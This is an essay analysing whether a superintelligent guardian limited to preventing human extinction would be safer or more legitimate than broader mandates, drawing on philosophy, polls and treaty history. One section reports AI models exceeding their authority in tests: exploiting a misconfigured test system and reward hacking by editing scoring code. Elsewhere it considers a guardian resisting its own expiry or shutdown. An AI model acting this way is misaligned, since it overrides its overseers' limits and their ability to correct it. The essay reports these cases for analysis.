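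Even so, a lower chance of the worst mistake would be a real gain, though the risks a narrow guardian leaves in place could outweigh it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad guardian has a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically and otherwise prevents every existential catastrophe. A narrow guardian, which prevents only extinction, has a 5 per cent chance of failing but leaves humanity with a risk r of some other existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe is then 90 per cent with the broad guardian and 0.95 × (1 − r) with the narrow one. The narrow guardian does better only if r is below about 5 per cent. If r is 20 per cent, its figure falls to 76 per cent.

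### What outsiders could check

A defender of the narrow mandate might concede all this about power and still prefer the mandate because outsiders could monitor compliance more easily. A guardian with authority only to prevent extinction would have to connect every intervention to a threat that could kill everyone, so a robot patrol at a polling station would be obvious evidence that something had gone wrong. A guardian that also had to prevent tyranny might have a plausible reason to be there.

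This is a good reply, especially if the guardian uses a strict trigger rule. Investigators could examine the virus the guardian had destroyed and check whether it could have infected everyone. *Low impact* similarly suggests that a reliable measure of impact could identify a plan's largest effects for human operators to examine, even if nobody trusted the measure to restrain the AI by itself. The guardian could submit a list of these effects before acting whenever there was time.

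The advantage would be much smaller under a sensitive trigger. A guardian that acts on a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction could argue that an unstable election might lead to nuclear war, and investigators would have to judge a long chain of guesses. They would also have to find any abuse among many honest errors. In the earlier example, the guardian raises about 100,000 false alarms, so another hundred unjustified raids would barely change the total. The guardian might also have to withhold the evidence that would show whether a raid was justified, because publishing the design of a deadly virus, for example, would help others make it.

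Investigators who found a serious fault in the guardian would still need a way to correct it. They could publish the evidence, but a guardian strong enough to resist every government could also resist them. An audit would therefore be most useful before the guardian had the power to carry out its full duty, while people could still switch it off.

### AI systems that exceed their authority

A guardian limited to preventing extinction is safe only if it stays within its authority when it could do much more. Existing AI systems have sometimes gone beyond what their developers intended, even on small, well-defined tasks.

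The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on its o1 AI model, describes a cybersecurity test in which the model had to break into a target that failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the target, which printed the answer. OpenAI had not meant to give the model that access, but the model was still pursuing the goal of the test.

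METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models raised their scores by changing the code that scored them or by finding stored answers, instead of doing the task as intended. Giving an AI a narrow assignment therefore does not ensure that it will stay within it.

These results provide little direct evidence about a superintelligence, because the guardian's builders might use a very different design and have much better methods for giving it goals. Both examples come from tests of older models, so they do not measure how often current systems exceed their authority in ordinary use. But they show that developers cannot assume a capable system will respect the limits of its assignment. A developer can withhold or correct a model that behaves badly in a test, but nobody could do this with a guardian that was already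 strong enough to resist being switched off.

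## Whether the narrow mandate is more legitimate

Even a guardian that never exceeded its authority would need a right to that authority. Governments usually base their claim to authority on elections or on a constitution their citizens accept, but nobody elects a guardian. A defender of the narrow mandate could reply that the guardian needs less permission than a government because it does much less.

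1. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive.
2. A mandate confined to human survival takes no side on the values that people dispute.
3. Power confined to an aim that everyone shares is legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept it as rightful and not just to obey it.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people who disagree about religion and the good life could share a just constitution. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because God wants faith to be sincere, and an atheist might support it because people should run their own lives. Human survival looks like an easy subject for such a consensus. A parent may want it for her grandchildren, and a physicist may want it so that people can finish working out the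 laws of physics.

The idea that power is easier to justify the less it does comes from Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the night-watchman ASI is named after. He thought a state would violate people's rights by taxing them to help the poor. The extinction-only guardian does far less than Nozick's state, since it doesn't stop murder.

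### How many people want humanity to survive

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but a sizeable minority don't. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. About 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said it would be bad. In both countries, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and between a fifth and a quarter said neither. These were small online samples, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest of the world.

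Some people who would welcome human extinction have worked-out reasons. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He wants humanity to die out by having no more children, without anyone being killed. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

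Rawls's overlapping consensus need only include reasonable views, by which he meant those whose holders will accept fair terms of cooperation with people who disagree. That might exclude someone who planned to kill everybody for the sake of better machines, but it would not exclude Benatar, who only wants to persuade people to stop having children. A guardian that kept the species going after he had succeeded would therefore be overruling a reasonable view.

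The argument is harder to apply to people who want humanity to survive and also want other things. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison on 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Other groups answered variations on the question. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

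| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| They kill zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| They make people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| They kill people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| They kill people, and any surviving humanity later reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% |

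An extinction-only guardian permits a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and stops one that kills everyone. When Schubert and his co-authors asked about these outcomes without describing the future that would follow survival, most participants did not think the difference between them was a greater loss than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to neglect the distant future. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so opinion might move towards the guardian's line if people thought about it for longer. But the version of the question that persuaded most people described a future without war, crime or sadness, which the guardian does not promise.

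Nobody asked these participants what a guardian should do, and a person can find extinction uniquely bad and still want the smaller catastrophe stopped. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63 per cent of Americans who were asked about extinction alone agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank eight priorities, put it sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People may have ranked it low because they were thinking of scarce public money, which would matter less to a guardian. Even so, these answers don't support a mandate that puts survival first and leaves out everything else.

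### Whether survival takes sides

The builders would make value judgements when they defined extinction. Even if everyone accepted their definition, the mandate would still rank survival above liberty and the relief of suffering, and some people rank these differently.

Recall the rebels who want to seize a permanent dictatorship's nuclear missiles, at a 0.2 per cent risk of human extinction. Suppose the uprising has a 20 per cent chance of ending the dictatorship. Let E be how bad extinction would be and T how bad it would be for the dictatorship to last for ever. Leaving other costs aside, the uprising is worth the risk when

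0.2 × T > 0.002 × E,

which is true whenever T is more than a hundredth of E. A guardian with a threshold of 0.1 per cent stops the uprising whatever the value of T. It therefore sides with people who think that permanent tyranny is less than 1 per cent as bad as extinction, and overrules everybody who thinks it is worse than that.

Liberal philosophers usually reply to objections like this that a government can be neutral in the reasons it gives, even though it can't be neutral in its effects. A law against murder frustrates a sect that believes in human sacrifice, but the justification for the law doesn't depend on a rival religion. The guardian's reason for preventing extinction seems just as impartial, because people have to be alive to pursue any aim.

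That reply supports a much wider mandate. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people need whatever their plans are, including basic liberties, opportunities and income. Someone in a prison camp can pursue very few aims. The reply also rests on a confusion between individual survival and the survival of humanity. My plans require my own survival, or that of the people I care about. The guardian guarantees only that some people will be alive, perhaps 40,000 of them, which doesn't help a family starving in a famine that it permits.

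A better defence relies on how much moral views agree. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise much of the research on existential risk for assuming a utilitarian and transhumanist idea of the future that few people share. They point out that philosophers with very different theories can agree that extinction would be bad but disagree about which other futures are worth protecting. Under Bostrom's definition, for example, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, though many people would be delighted with that world. Cremer and Kemp suggest that some researchers might do better to study extinction alone than try to specify every good future.

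One advantage of the narrow mandate is that a guardian trying to prevent every existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense might force technological progress on people who don't want it. But nearly everyone opposes genocide and slavery in principle, as they do extinction, and a mandate could cover all three without deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy.

### Agreeing on an aim and accepting a ruler

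People can want humanity to survive without consenting to a guardian, and the third premise conflates the two. Everyone in a block of flats wants to prevent fires, but that doesn't entitle one resident to keep a key to every flat, inspect the kitchens at night and lock up anyone who tries to take the keys back. The others might want an alarm, or an inspector they can dismiss.

Toby Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They point out that one person may gladly accept a risk, or a proposed protection, that another considers reckless. Their example is Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system, which they expect some people to like and others to find appalling. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely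 to produce. The guardian's builders would be an elite in this sense, even if they gave it only a modest duty.

Polls suggest that the wish to survive may even lead people to oppose the guardian. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 per cent thought that humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 66 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, rising to 79 per cent among those who knew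 most about what current AI can do.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 survey, campaigns on this subject and organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". On present evidence, a guardian would fail that test in the United States.

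These polls were about companies or AI in general. None described a guardian with one duty, built under an international treaty, which people might prefer. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked near the top, and technology companies ranked fourth.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, asked a more relevant question, telling participants to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but two-thirds were under 35 and all had reliable internet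 access. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of its work in 2025, reports that 28 per cent of participants thought an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

Legitimacy also depends on how much humans are involved. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment on decisions in public administration. Participants thought AI more legitimate when it supported human officials than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected decisions that AI made alone. A guardian would have to make decisions alone if it had only minutes to stop a virus.

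Defenders of the narrow mandate could compare the guardian to the automatic brake on a train. Passengers accept the brake in advance and don't expect to be consulted each time it stops the train. People could likewise approve the guardian's mandate and let it apply the rule. The comparison is fair if the trigger rule is strict, because the guardian would act only when something was about to kill everyone. It is poor if the trigger is sensitive, because that leaves far more to the guardian's judgement. Passengers can also have a faulty brake removed, whereas people who regretted approving the guardian, or who were born later and never approved it, could do nothing unless its makers had included a way to amend its mandate.

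Even without consent, necessity could justify stopping a particular catastrophe, and perhaps building a temporary guardian, but it gives much weaker support to a permanent one. Suppose the world were about to discover a black ball from Bostrom's urn, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, and only a guardian could prevent this. Its builders might be right to act without permission, just as a passenger may grab the wheel without taking a vote if a bus driver faints. But the emergency doesn't entitle the passenger to keep driving the bus after it has ended.

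### What rival states might sign

Governments could agree to a guardian even if their citizens would not have chosen it. The narrow mandate should be easier for them to agree on, because no government wants everyone to die and each extra duty may give some government a reason to refuse.

Suppose four great powers each have a veto, and we measure each power's gain against having no guardian. A ban on invasions would make three of them safer, but the fourth hopes to conquer a neighbour.

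| Proposal | Each of the three powers | The fourth power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only guardian | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Guardian that also bans invasions | 18 | −5 | 49 |
| The same, but each of the three pays the fourth 5.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 49 |

All four would sign the extinction-only treaty. The fourth would veto the ban on invasions, even though the ban creates more value in total. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raised roughly this objection, doubting that any major power would give up war as a last resort. The commenter also expected governments to resist the ban on underhanded negotiation, because most negotiation uses some kind of leverage.

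The last row shows the reason for the proposal's greater optimism. If the extra duty is worth enough to the states that want it, they can pay the others to accept it, and everyone does better than under the narrow treaty. The proposal compares this to the drafting of the United States Constitution, when the states disagreed about representation and the slave trade but reached a compromise because each preferred almost any compromise to having no union.

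The comparison is more awkward than it seems meant to be. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and the people harmed by that compromise had no seat there. An exception letting China invade Taiwan would likewise harm people who had no say in it. The extinction-only mandate extends such an exception by leaving every possible victim of a war unprotected.

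Those victims would have little reason to sign. A small country with a hostile neighbour would have to accept inspections of its laboratories, and could no longer deter an invasion by threatening a war that might kill everyone. In return, both countries would be safe from human extinction, but the neighbour could still invade. The small country might sign if it thought extinction likely enough. Otherwise it would hold out for a promise of protection from invasion, which a treaty limited to the narrow mandate could not offer.

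The great powers could build the guardian without the consent of weaker states. Rawls would call the result a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side accepts because of the present balance of power. He contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, which people would go on supporting even if they became strong enough to break it. A treaty that the strong accept because it leaves them free to attack the weak is a *modus vivendi*. It could still be worth having, since a truce between nuclear powers may save everybody, but it gives the weak no reason to regard the guardian as legitimate.

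The narrow mandate could also make inspections easier to accept. One reader of the proposal suggested a force that looked only for self-replicating weapons. An AI inspector could erase everything except its report on the weapons, whereas a human inspector can't forget the trade secrets or love letters they come across. People might then allow far more monitoring than they would allow the police. Another reader replied that nobody would believe by default that the AI would erase the rest, and that even an honest system would set a precedent that later governments would be tempted to use for other purposes.

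Rival powers would need proof of the guardian's real aims whatever its mandate said. Under the night-watchman proposal, they would first agree on a written list of duties, then watch the training closely enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. If they still didn't trust each other, they could build two guardians. A Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. One worry raised in the proposal is that the two would clash if China attacked Taiwan. Two extinction-only guardians would have less to fight about, because both would ignore that war unless it threatened the species. That is a considerable advantage, but it would leave Taiwan without either guardian's protection.

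### Responsibility for standing by

In the earlier example, a government sets out to kill a minority of two million people while the guardian watches. It is doubtful whether anyone can blame a machine for following its mandate, but it is easier to judge the people who wrote that mandate.

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so that pushing a child into a river is worse than failing to pull one out. On this view, the killers are guilty of the genocide, and the guardian's makers have at most failed to prevent it. James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with two cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the second, a man goes to do the same, finds the boy has slipped and is already drowning, and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

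Both men want the boy dead, while the guardian's makers need not want anyone to die. But people who accept the distinction usually agree that it doesn't excuse someone who could save a life with little risk or sacrifice. The ordinary excuses are that a rescue is dangerous or expensive, or might fail. None of these applies if the guardian can stop the killing without hurting anybody.

The makers could argue that they have left nobody worse off. Without the guardian the genocide would have happened anyway, and the virus might have killed the minority even sooner. An engineer who builds a dam against floods isn't to blame for failing to stop earthquakes. This defense holds only as long as the guardian doesn't also take protection away, as someone would by holding back a swimmer on the way to a drowning child. One commenter on the night-watchman proposal imagines a state that begins a genocide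 against a regional minority, which then tries to secede, and asks whether the machine would let other powers intervene. An extinction-only guardian would let them send an ordinary army but not a rival superintelligence that could overpower the guardian, even if nothing else could arrive in time.

Nozick's theory doesn't help the makers here. He imagines people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. One agency becomes dominant and forbids outsiders to enforce their rights themselves, because they might punish the innocent. If it then protects only its paying customers, it is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state. He argues that it is not entitled to remain one, because its ban has left the outsiders less able to defend themselves and it owes them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them as well. He thinks a night-watchman state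 could arise this way without violating anyone's rights.

The extinction-only guardian looks much more like the ultraminimal state. It bars everyone else from the most powerful means of defence, yet protects nobody from murder or conquest. By Nozick's reasoning, it would owe something to each person whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, though it would not have to prevent every harm. It would owe nothing to a minority that would never have had a powerful AI, or an ally with one, because the ban took nothing from them. But AI could become the normal means of defence, as armies are now, and then the ban would disadvantage nearly everyone.

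International law also links responsibility to power. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it. The court said the duty depends partly on how much influence a state has over the killers. If states that had signed the Genocide Convention built a guardian able to stop any genocide, and deliberately left genocide out of its mandate, they would struggle to show that they had done what they could.

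The makers could say that a power to stop genocide was too dangerous to give to a machine. That is the only good answer I can find for them, and it works only if the narrow mandate is much safer, since otherwise they have let people die for nothing. If it is much safer, they resemble a government that denies its police a power that would save some lives because it expects the police to abuse it.

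### Libya and the limits of a mandate

Governments have tried to write a narrow mandate to protect people. In 2005, after failing to stop mass killing in Rwanda and Bosnia, the UN's member states endorsed the Responsibility to Protect. They agreed that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council if a state was manifestly failing to do so and peaceful means were inadequate.

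The declaration weakens the claim that survival is the only aim the world shares, because governments with very different politics agreed to oppose all four crimes, which the extinction-only guardian would usually permit. But they agreed to much less than a guardian. They found it easier to agree on a list of crimes than to let anybody else decide when to use force, so they would decide case by case, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto action.

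In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the Libyan city of Benghazi, where a rebellion had begun. The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO's air campaign lasted about seven months, and in October rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

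Russia, China and others complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France had written in April that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, though they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Their supporters argued that civilians would never be safe while he commanded an army. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

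The argument for the drift wasn't absurd, since the resolution allowed all necessary measures and removing the man who gives the orders may well be necessary to protect the people he threatens. A guardian told to prevent extinction by whatever means were necessary could reason the same way about a reckless ruler with nuclear weapons. A ban on removing governments, like the one a minimising guardian would need, would restrain it more firmly than the rule to use the smallest effective intervention.

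Libya also shows that states can withhold their consent from later resolutions when they think a mandate has grown. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. The veto was terrible for many Syrians, but it gave governments that felt deceived a way to respond, and states would have no later vote to use this way under a permanent guardian.

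## Adding further duties, term limits and powers of amendment

The guardian's builders could try to close some of the gaps before switching it on by adding duties to its mandate, or by leaving it with one duty and limiting how long the mandate lasts and who can change it. Each extra duty would give the guardian another reason to use force, and people would have a reason to seize any power to change the mandate.

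### Four possible duties

Preventing unrecovered collapse looks like the smallest addition, because Bostrom defines that outcome, like extinction, in descriptive terms. But the guardian would have to forecast whether the survivors of a disaster would ever rebuild, and it might take thousands of years to find out if the forecast was right. The duty would also protect fewer people than it seems to. In a draft, Rodriguez put the chance of recovery at 97 per cent or more, even after a very deep collapse. A guardian that put it at 99.5 per cent, and acted only on risks above 1 per cent, would still permit the war that killed 7.2 billion people.

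A guardian that only helped survivors after a collapse, with seeds and textbooks, could see whether people were rebuilding, so it would rely less on forecasts. It would also hardly need force. This duty seems worth adding to almost any mandate, provided it does not extend to everything Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, which includes progress that levels off a little above today's level.

A duty to prevent mass atrocity would save far more lives. The guardian would judge what people were doing now, without forecasting the next thousand years. If the builders defined an atrocity as the deliberate killing of more than a million civilians, the duty would also cover most large nuclear wars, and so might prevent more collapses than a duty to prevent collapse.

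But this duty would draw the guardian into countries and keep it there. If it disabled the trucks of an army sent to kill a minority of two million people, the government that sent the army would still rule the area and could try again. The guardian could stay and block every attempt, which would in effect give the minority its own border, or it could remove the government. Either way, it would be deciding who governs a territory. A government that knew the limit could also kill 900,000 people without triggering the guardian's intervention.

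A ban on permanent lock-in would mean using force against people who had killed nobody. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the reasoning for such a ban in its discussion of space. It imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave up all of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. Such a treaty should not bind anyone today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away.

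One commenter thought a ban on such claims unnecessary because later powers would ignore them. Most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between themselves. This is a fair reply as long as later powers are strong enough to ignore a claim. If star systems are as easy to defend as Forethought thinks plausible, the first owners could keep them even if everyone else rejected their claims.

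The broadest duty, to prevent every existential catastrophe, would require the guardian to know what a good future is. It could also require the guardian to oppose a free and contented society that was wasting most of its potential. Under Bostrom's classification, this duty would still not cover a genocide from which humanity as a whole recovered.

A duty to prevent existential catastrophe might also lapse when people still needed it. An irreversible dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, so once one was in place, the guardian would have no potential left to protect and no reason to stop an asteroid from killing the dictator's subjects. Bostrom notes that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. A guardian that reasoned this way might let humanity die out to spare it a permanent hell. Builders who wanted to rule that out would have to keep the duty to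 prevent extinction separate.

The table compares the extinction-only mandate with mandates that add one duty to it.

| Mandate | Gap it closes | New judgement | New occasions for force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | None of the gaps | None beyond what counts as human extinction and how likely it is | None beyond threats of extinction, such as deadly viruses and rival superintelligences |
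| Adds unrecovered collapse | Survivors who never rebuild | Whether people will recover, perhaps over thousands of years | Wars and other disasters that would leave many people alive |
| Adds mass atrocity | Genocide, mass enslavement and deliberate famine | How many victims are enough, and who is responsible | Action inside countries against their own governments |
| Adds permanent lock-in | Permanent dictatorship, early division of space, perhaps loss of control to AI | Whether people can still freely change an arrangement | Action against regimes, companies and treaties that kill nobody |
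| Adds existential catastrophe in general | Every permanent and drastic loss of potential, including a pleasant future that wastes most of it | What a good future is | Action against free and contented societies |

### Lock-in and the means of repair

Lock-in differs from the other gaps because it can stop people from ever closing them. Suppose people adopt a cruel institution and, while they are free to change course, have a 20 per cent chance of abolishing it each century. The institution will last five centuries on average. If a locked-in regime protects it and civilisation lasts a million years, it will last two thousand times as long.

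Bostrom's more general reason for keeping options open is that people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He therefore sees great value in preserving, and if possible improving, their ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. He wants humanity to gain far better judgement, coordination and technology without corrupting its values. A world dictatorship could have excellent technology and coordination, but one person's judgement and values would decide how to use them.

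MacAskill uses the word "viatopia", meaning roughly "by way of this place", for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep many careers open. He suggests that some things would help a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A society also needs to keep a wide variety of futures possible, and to let better arguments win over time.

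An extinction-only guardian provides part of one item on that list. Adding a ban on lock-in would also protect the freedom to pursue the rest, without anyone having to tell the guardian which future to aim for. This is the strongest argument for adding a single duty to the mandate, but it assumes that people who are free to repair other failures usually can, and that a machine can recognise a lock-in.

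The first claim has large exceptions. Political freedom can't undo a genocide or a collapse caused by extreme warming. People can also leave a wrong in place for centuries while free to end it, as they have with the suffering of farmed animals. A ban on lock-in preserves a chance of repair, which is worth more while the damage is still going on than after the victims have died. The ban therefore doesn't replace a duty to prevent atrocities.

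Lock-in can be hard to recognise. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. For example, if two constitutions each have an even chance of prevailing in the long run, and a war shifts the odds to 90 to 10, the war might count as a lock-in event. The abolition of slavery could also count as one if it made slavery's return very unlikely. Forethought accepts that the definition sets no precise threshold.

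*Here Are The Pathways*, a post about how lock-in might happen, defines it as a feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", that stays stable for centuries or longer. Since lock-in is only typically negative, the guardian would have the difficult task of telling a tyranny from a good constitution that lasts. Forethought wants a viatopia to be both open and stable, with structures secure enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

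A guardian might therefore permit a permanent rule if it protects people's ability to change other rules. This test would allow Germany's ban on abolishing democracy but not a permanent ban on opposition parties. The test does not require a complete theory of the good, but it has drawbacks. For example, the guardian would have to strike down a permanent ban on factory farming, because that ban protects animals but not people's ability to change other rules.

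A ruler could also nominally pass the test by holding a referendum every year. Forethought expects that a future dictator could design citizens, both artificial and biological, to support the regime, and would then need neither surveillance nor rigged votes. The guardian would have to decide whether these citizens' support was really their own. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raised a milder version of the problem, in which a superintelligence controlled by the United States or China might try to disrupt the other country's culture, and a watchman would struggle to separate illegitimate propaganda from ordinary persuasion.

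The guardian must also decide when to act. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then another forty. The decisive moment may come long before anything looks permanent. Forethought suggests that the American founders may have passed such a point in 1787 without knowing it, if the United States goes on to build its constitutional values into the institutions of a world with superintelligence. A guardian that acted on early signs of lock-in would have had to judge whether to allow the Constitutional Convention.

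A guardian stronger than every government could wait before acting, because it could still remove a regime that nobody else could. It might act only after a regime had spent thirty years denying its subjects any way to replace it, and then only to let them vote. That would prevent many false alarms, but a generation would lose its freedom. It would also work badly against a regime that had spent those thirty years redesigning its citizens' minds, since they might vote to keep it. To prevent such changes, the guardian would have to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

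A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that most harmful lock-ins are themselves existential catastrophes. If so, banning lock-in would achieve much of what the broadest mandate, to prevent existential catastrophe in general, is meant to achieve, and the guardian could leave open which future is best. But a guardian that had to prevent every lock-in would also have to prevent its own permanence.

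### An expiry date

The builders could give the guardian a limited term. Goertzel's AI Nanny must give up control within 200 years. Goertzel suggests that if people still did not know how to create a good successor by then, they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they learned how after only 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180, which he thinks would be bearable.

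Thomas Jefferson wanted shorter terms, arguing in a letter quoted by Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should likewise need reauthorisation, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computation. It cites Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful precedent. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

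Intelsat's members could negotiate slowly because nobody would die if the talks failed. If the risk of extinction without a guardian were 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year gap between one guardian and the next would carry a risk of about 1 per cent. An extinction-only guardian would also have a reason to prevent its own expiry, since switching it off makes extinction more likely. The builders would have to write the expiry date into its goals, as Goertzel does, because a treaty clause would not bind a machine stronger than the signatories.

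Whoever is most powerful when the guardian comes up for renewal has the best chance of controlling the decision. A dictator who ruled the world in year 20 could renew the guardian if it kept dangerous weapons from rebels, or let it lapse if its limits on AI had become inconvenient. An automatic expiry would work even then, because it wouldn't need the dictator's permission. But it might not free anyone, because the limits on superintelligence would disappear for everybody and the dictator would probably own the most computers.

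### Amendment and interpretation

If the guardian is meant to last, someone may need the power to correct its mandate. Forethought points out that the most obvious arrangement gives the final say over a superintelligence's constitution to the governing board of the project that built it. That board could grow into something like a world government, so anyone who wanted to rule the world would try to control it. The night-watchman proposal would require a consensus of the world's major powers to amend the guardian's duties or retire it.

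Requiring consensus to change the mandate blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose five major powers decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary correction and a 20 per cent chance of supporting a harmful change. All five would support the necessary correction about 33 per cent of the time and the harmful change about 0.03 per cent of the time.

If all five must agree, the correction passes with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and the harmful change with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If four votes are enough, the figures rise to about 74 per cent and 0.7 per cent. Requiring four votes looks better if a harmful amendment would do only limited damage, but perhaps not if it could give a tyrant control of the guardian.

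Neither rule helps if one ruler controls all five governments, because that ruler can then produce a consensus alone. If the builders told the guardian to count only votes by free governments, it would have to distinguish free governments from captured ones, which is the judgement they hoped to avoid by leaving lock-in out of the mandate. And once a dictator had captured the whole world, no free governments would be left to vote, so nobody could use the procedure to add the duty that might have stopped the dictator.

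The veto that Goertzel gave to a strong majority of humans would be harder for a few governments to capture, since it depends on what billions of people think. But it could only stop the guardian from acting, so a majority could not use it to order the guardian to overthrow a dictator. Frightened or redesigned citizens might also oppose their own rescue.

The mandate will also need interpretation, since nobody can foresee every case. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compares this to the work of courts, and suggests giving the job to a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance. The ASI could instead simulate what a chosen panel would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by their strength. But a ruler could replace the members of a living panel, and after a conquest the bargain would give the conqueror everything.

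The simulated panel would be much harder to capture, because nobody can bribe or arrest it. It would still exist in a captured world, and it could settle questions such as whether uploads are human. But it would apply its founding members' opinions forever, unless the simulation let them learn and change their minds. Under an extinction-only mandate, it also could not do much about a dictatorship. To help, it would have to rule that people who have lost their freedom are extinct, and a panel willing to redefine the word that broadly could redefine it in other ways too.

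### More than one guardian

The builders could also divide the guardian's power. The night-watchman proposal suggests separate systems for biological threats, dangerous AI and negotiations between countries. It also suggests dividing power as branches of government do, with one system choosing an action, another checking that the mandate allows it and a third carrying it out.

How well this works depends on whether the guardians must agree. Suppose two of them watch the whole world, and each independently misses one threat in a hundred. If either can act alone, only one threat in 10,000 gets past both, but there are nearly twice as many false alarms. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but about two threats in a hundred get through. For a threat that could kill everyone, the builders would probably let either guardian act alone, and so give up much of the protection against abuse.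 The guardians may also not be independent if both learned from the same data.

A commenter on the proposal preferred guardians with completely separate territories. People could move to a territory whose rules suited them, and some guardians might be lax about AI or space travel. The commenter welcomed this laxity as a protection against worldwide totalitarianism. Separate territories are the only remedy here that could keep part of the world free after a dictator had captured another part. The others are mostly ways to repair a world that someone has already captured.

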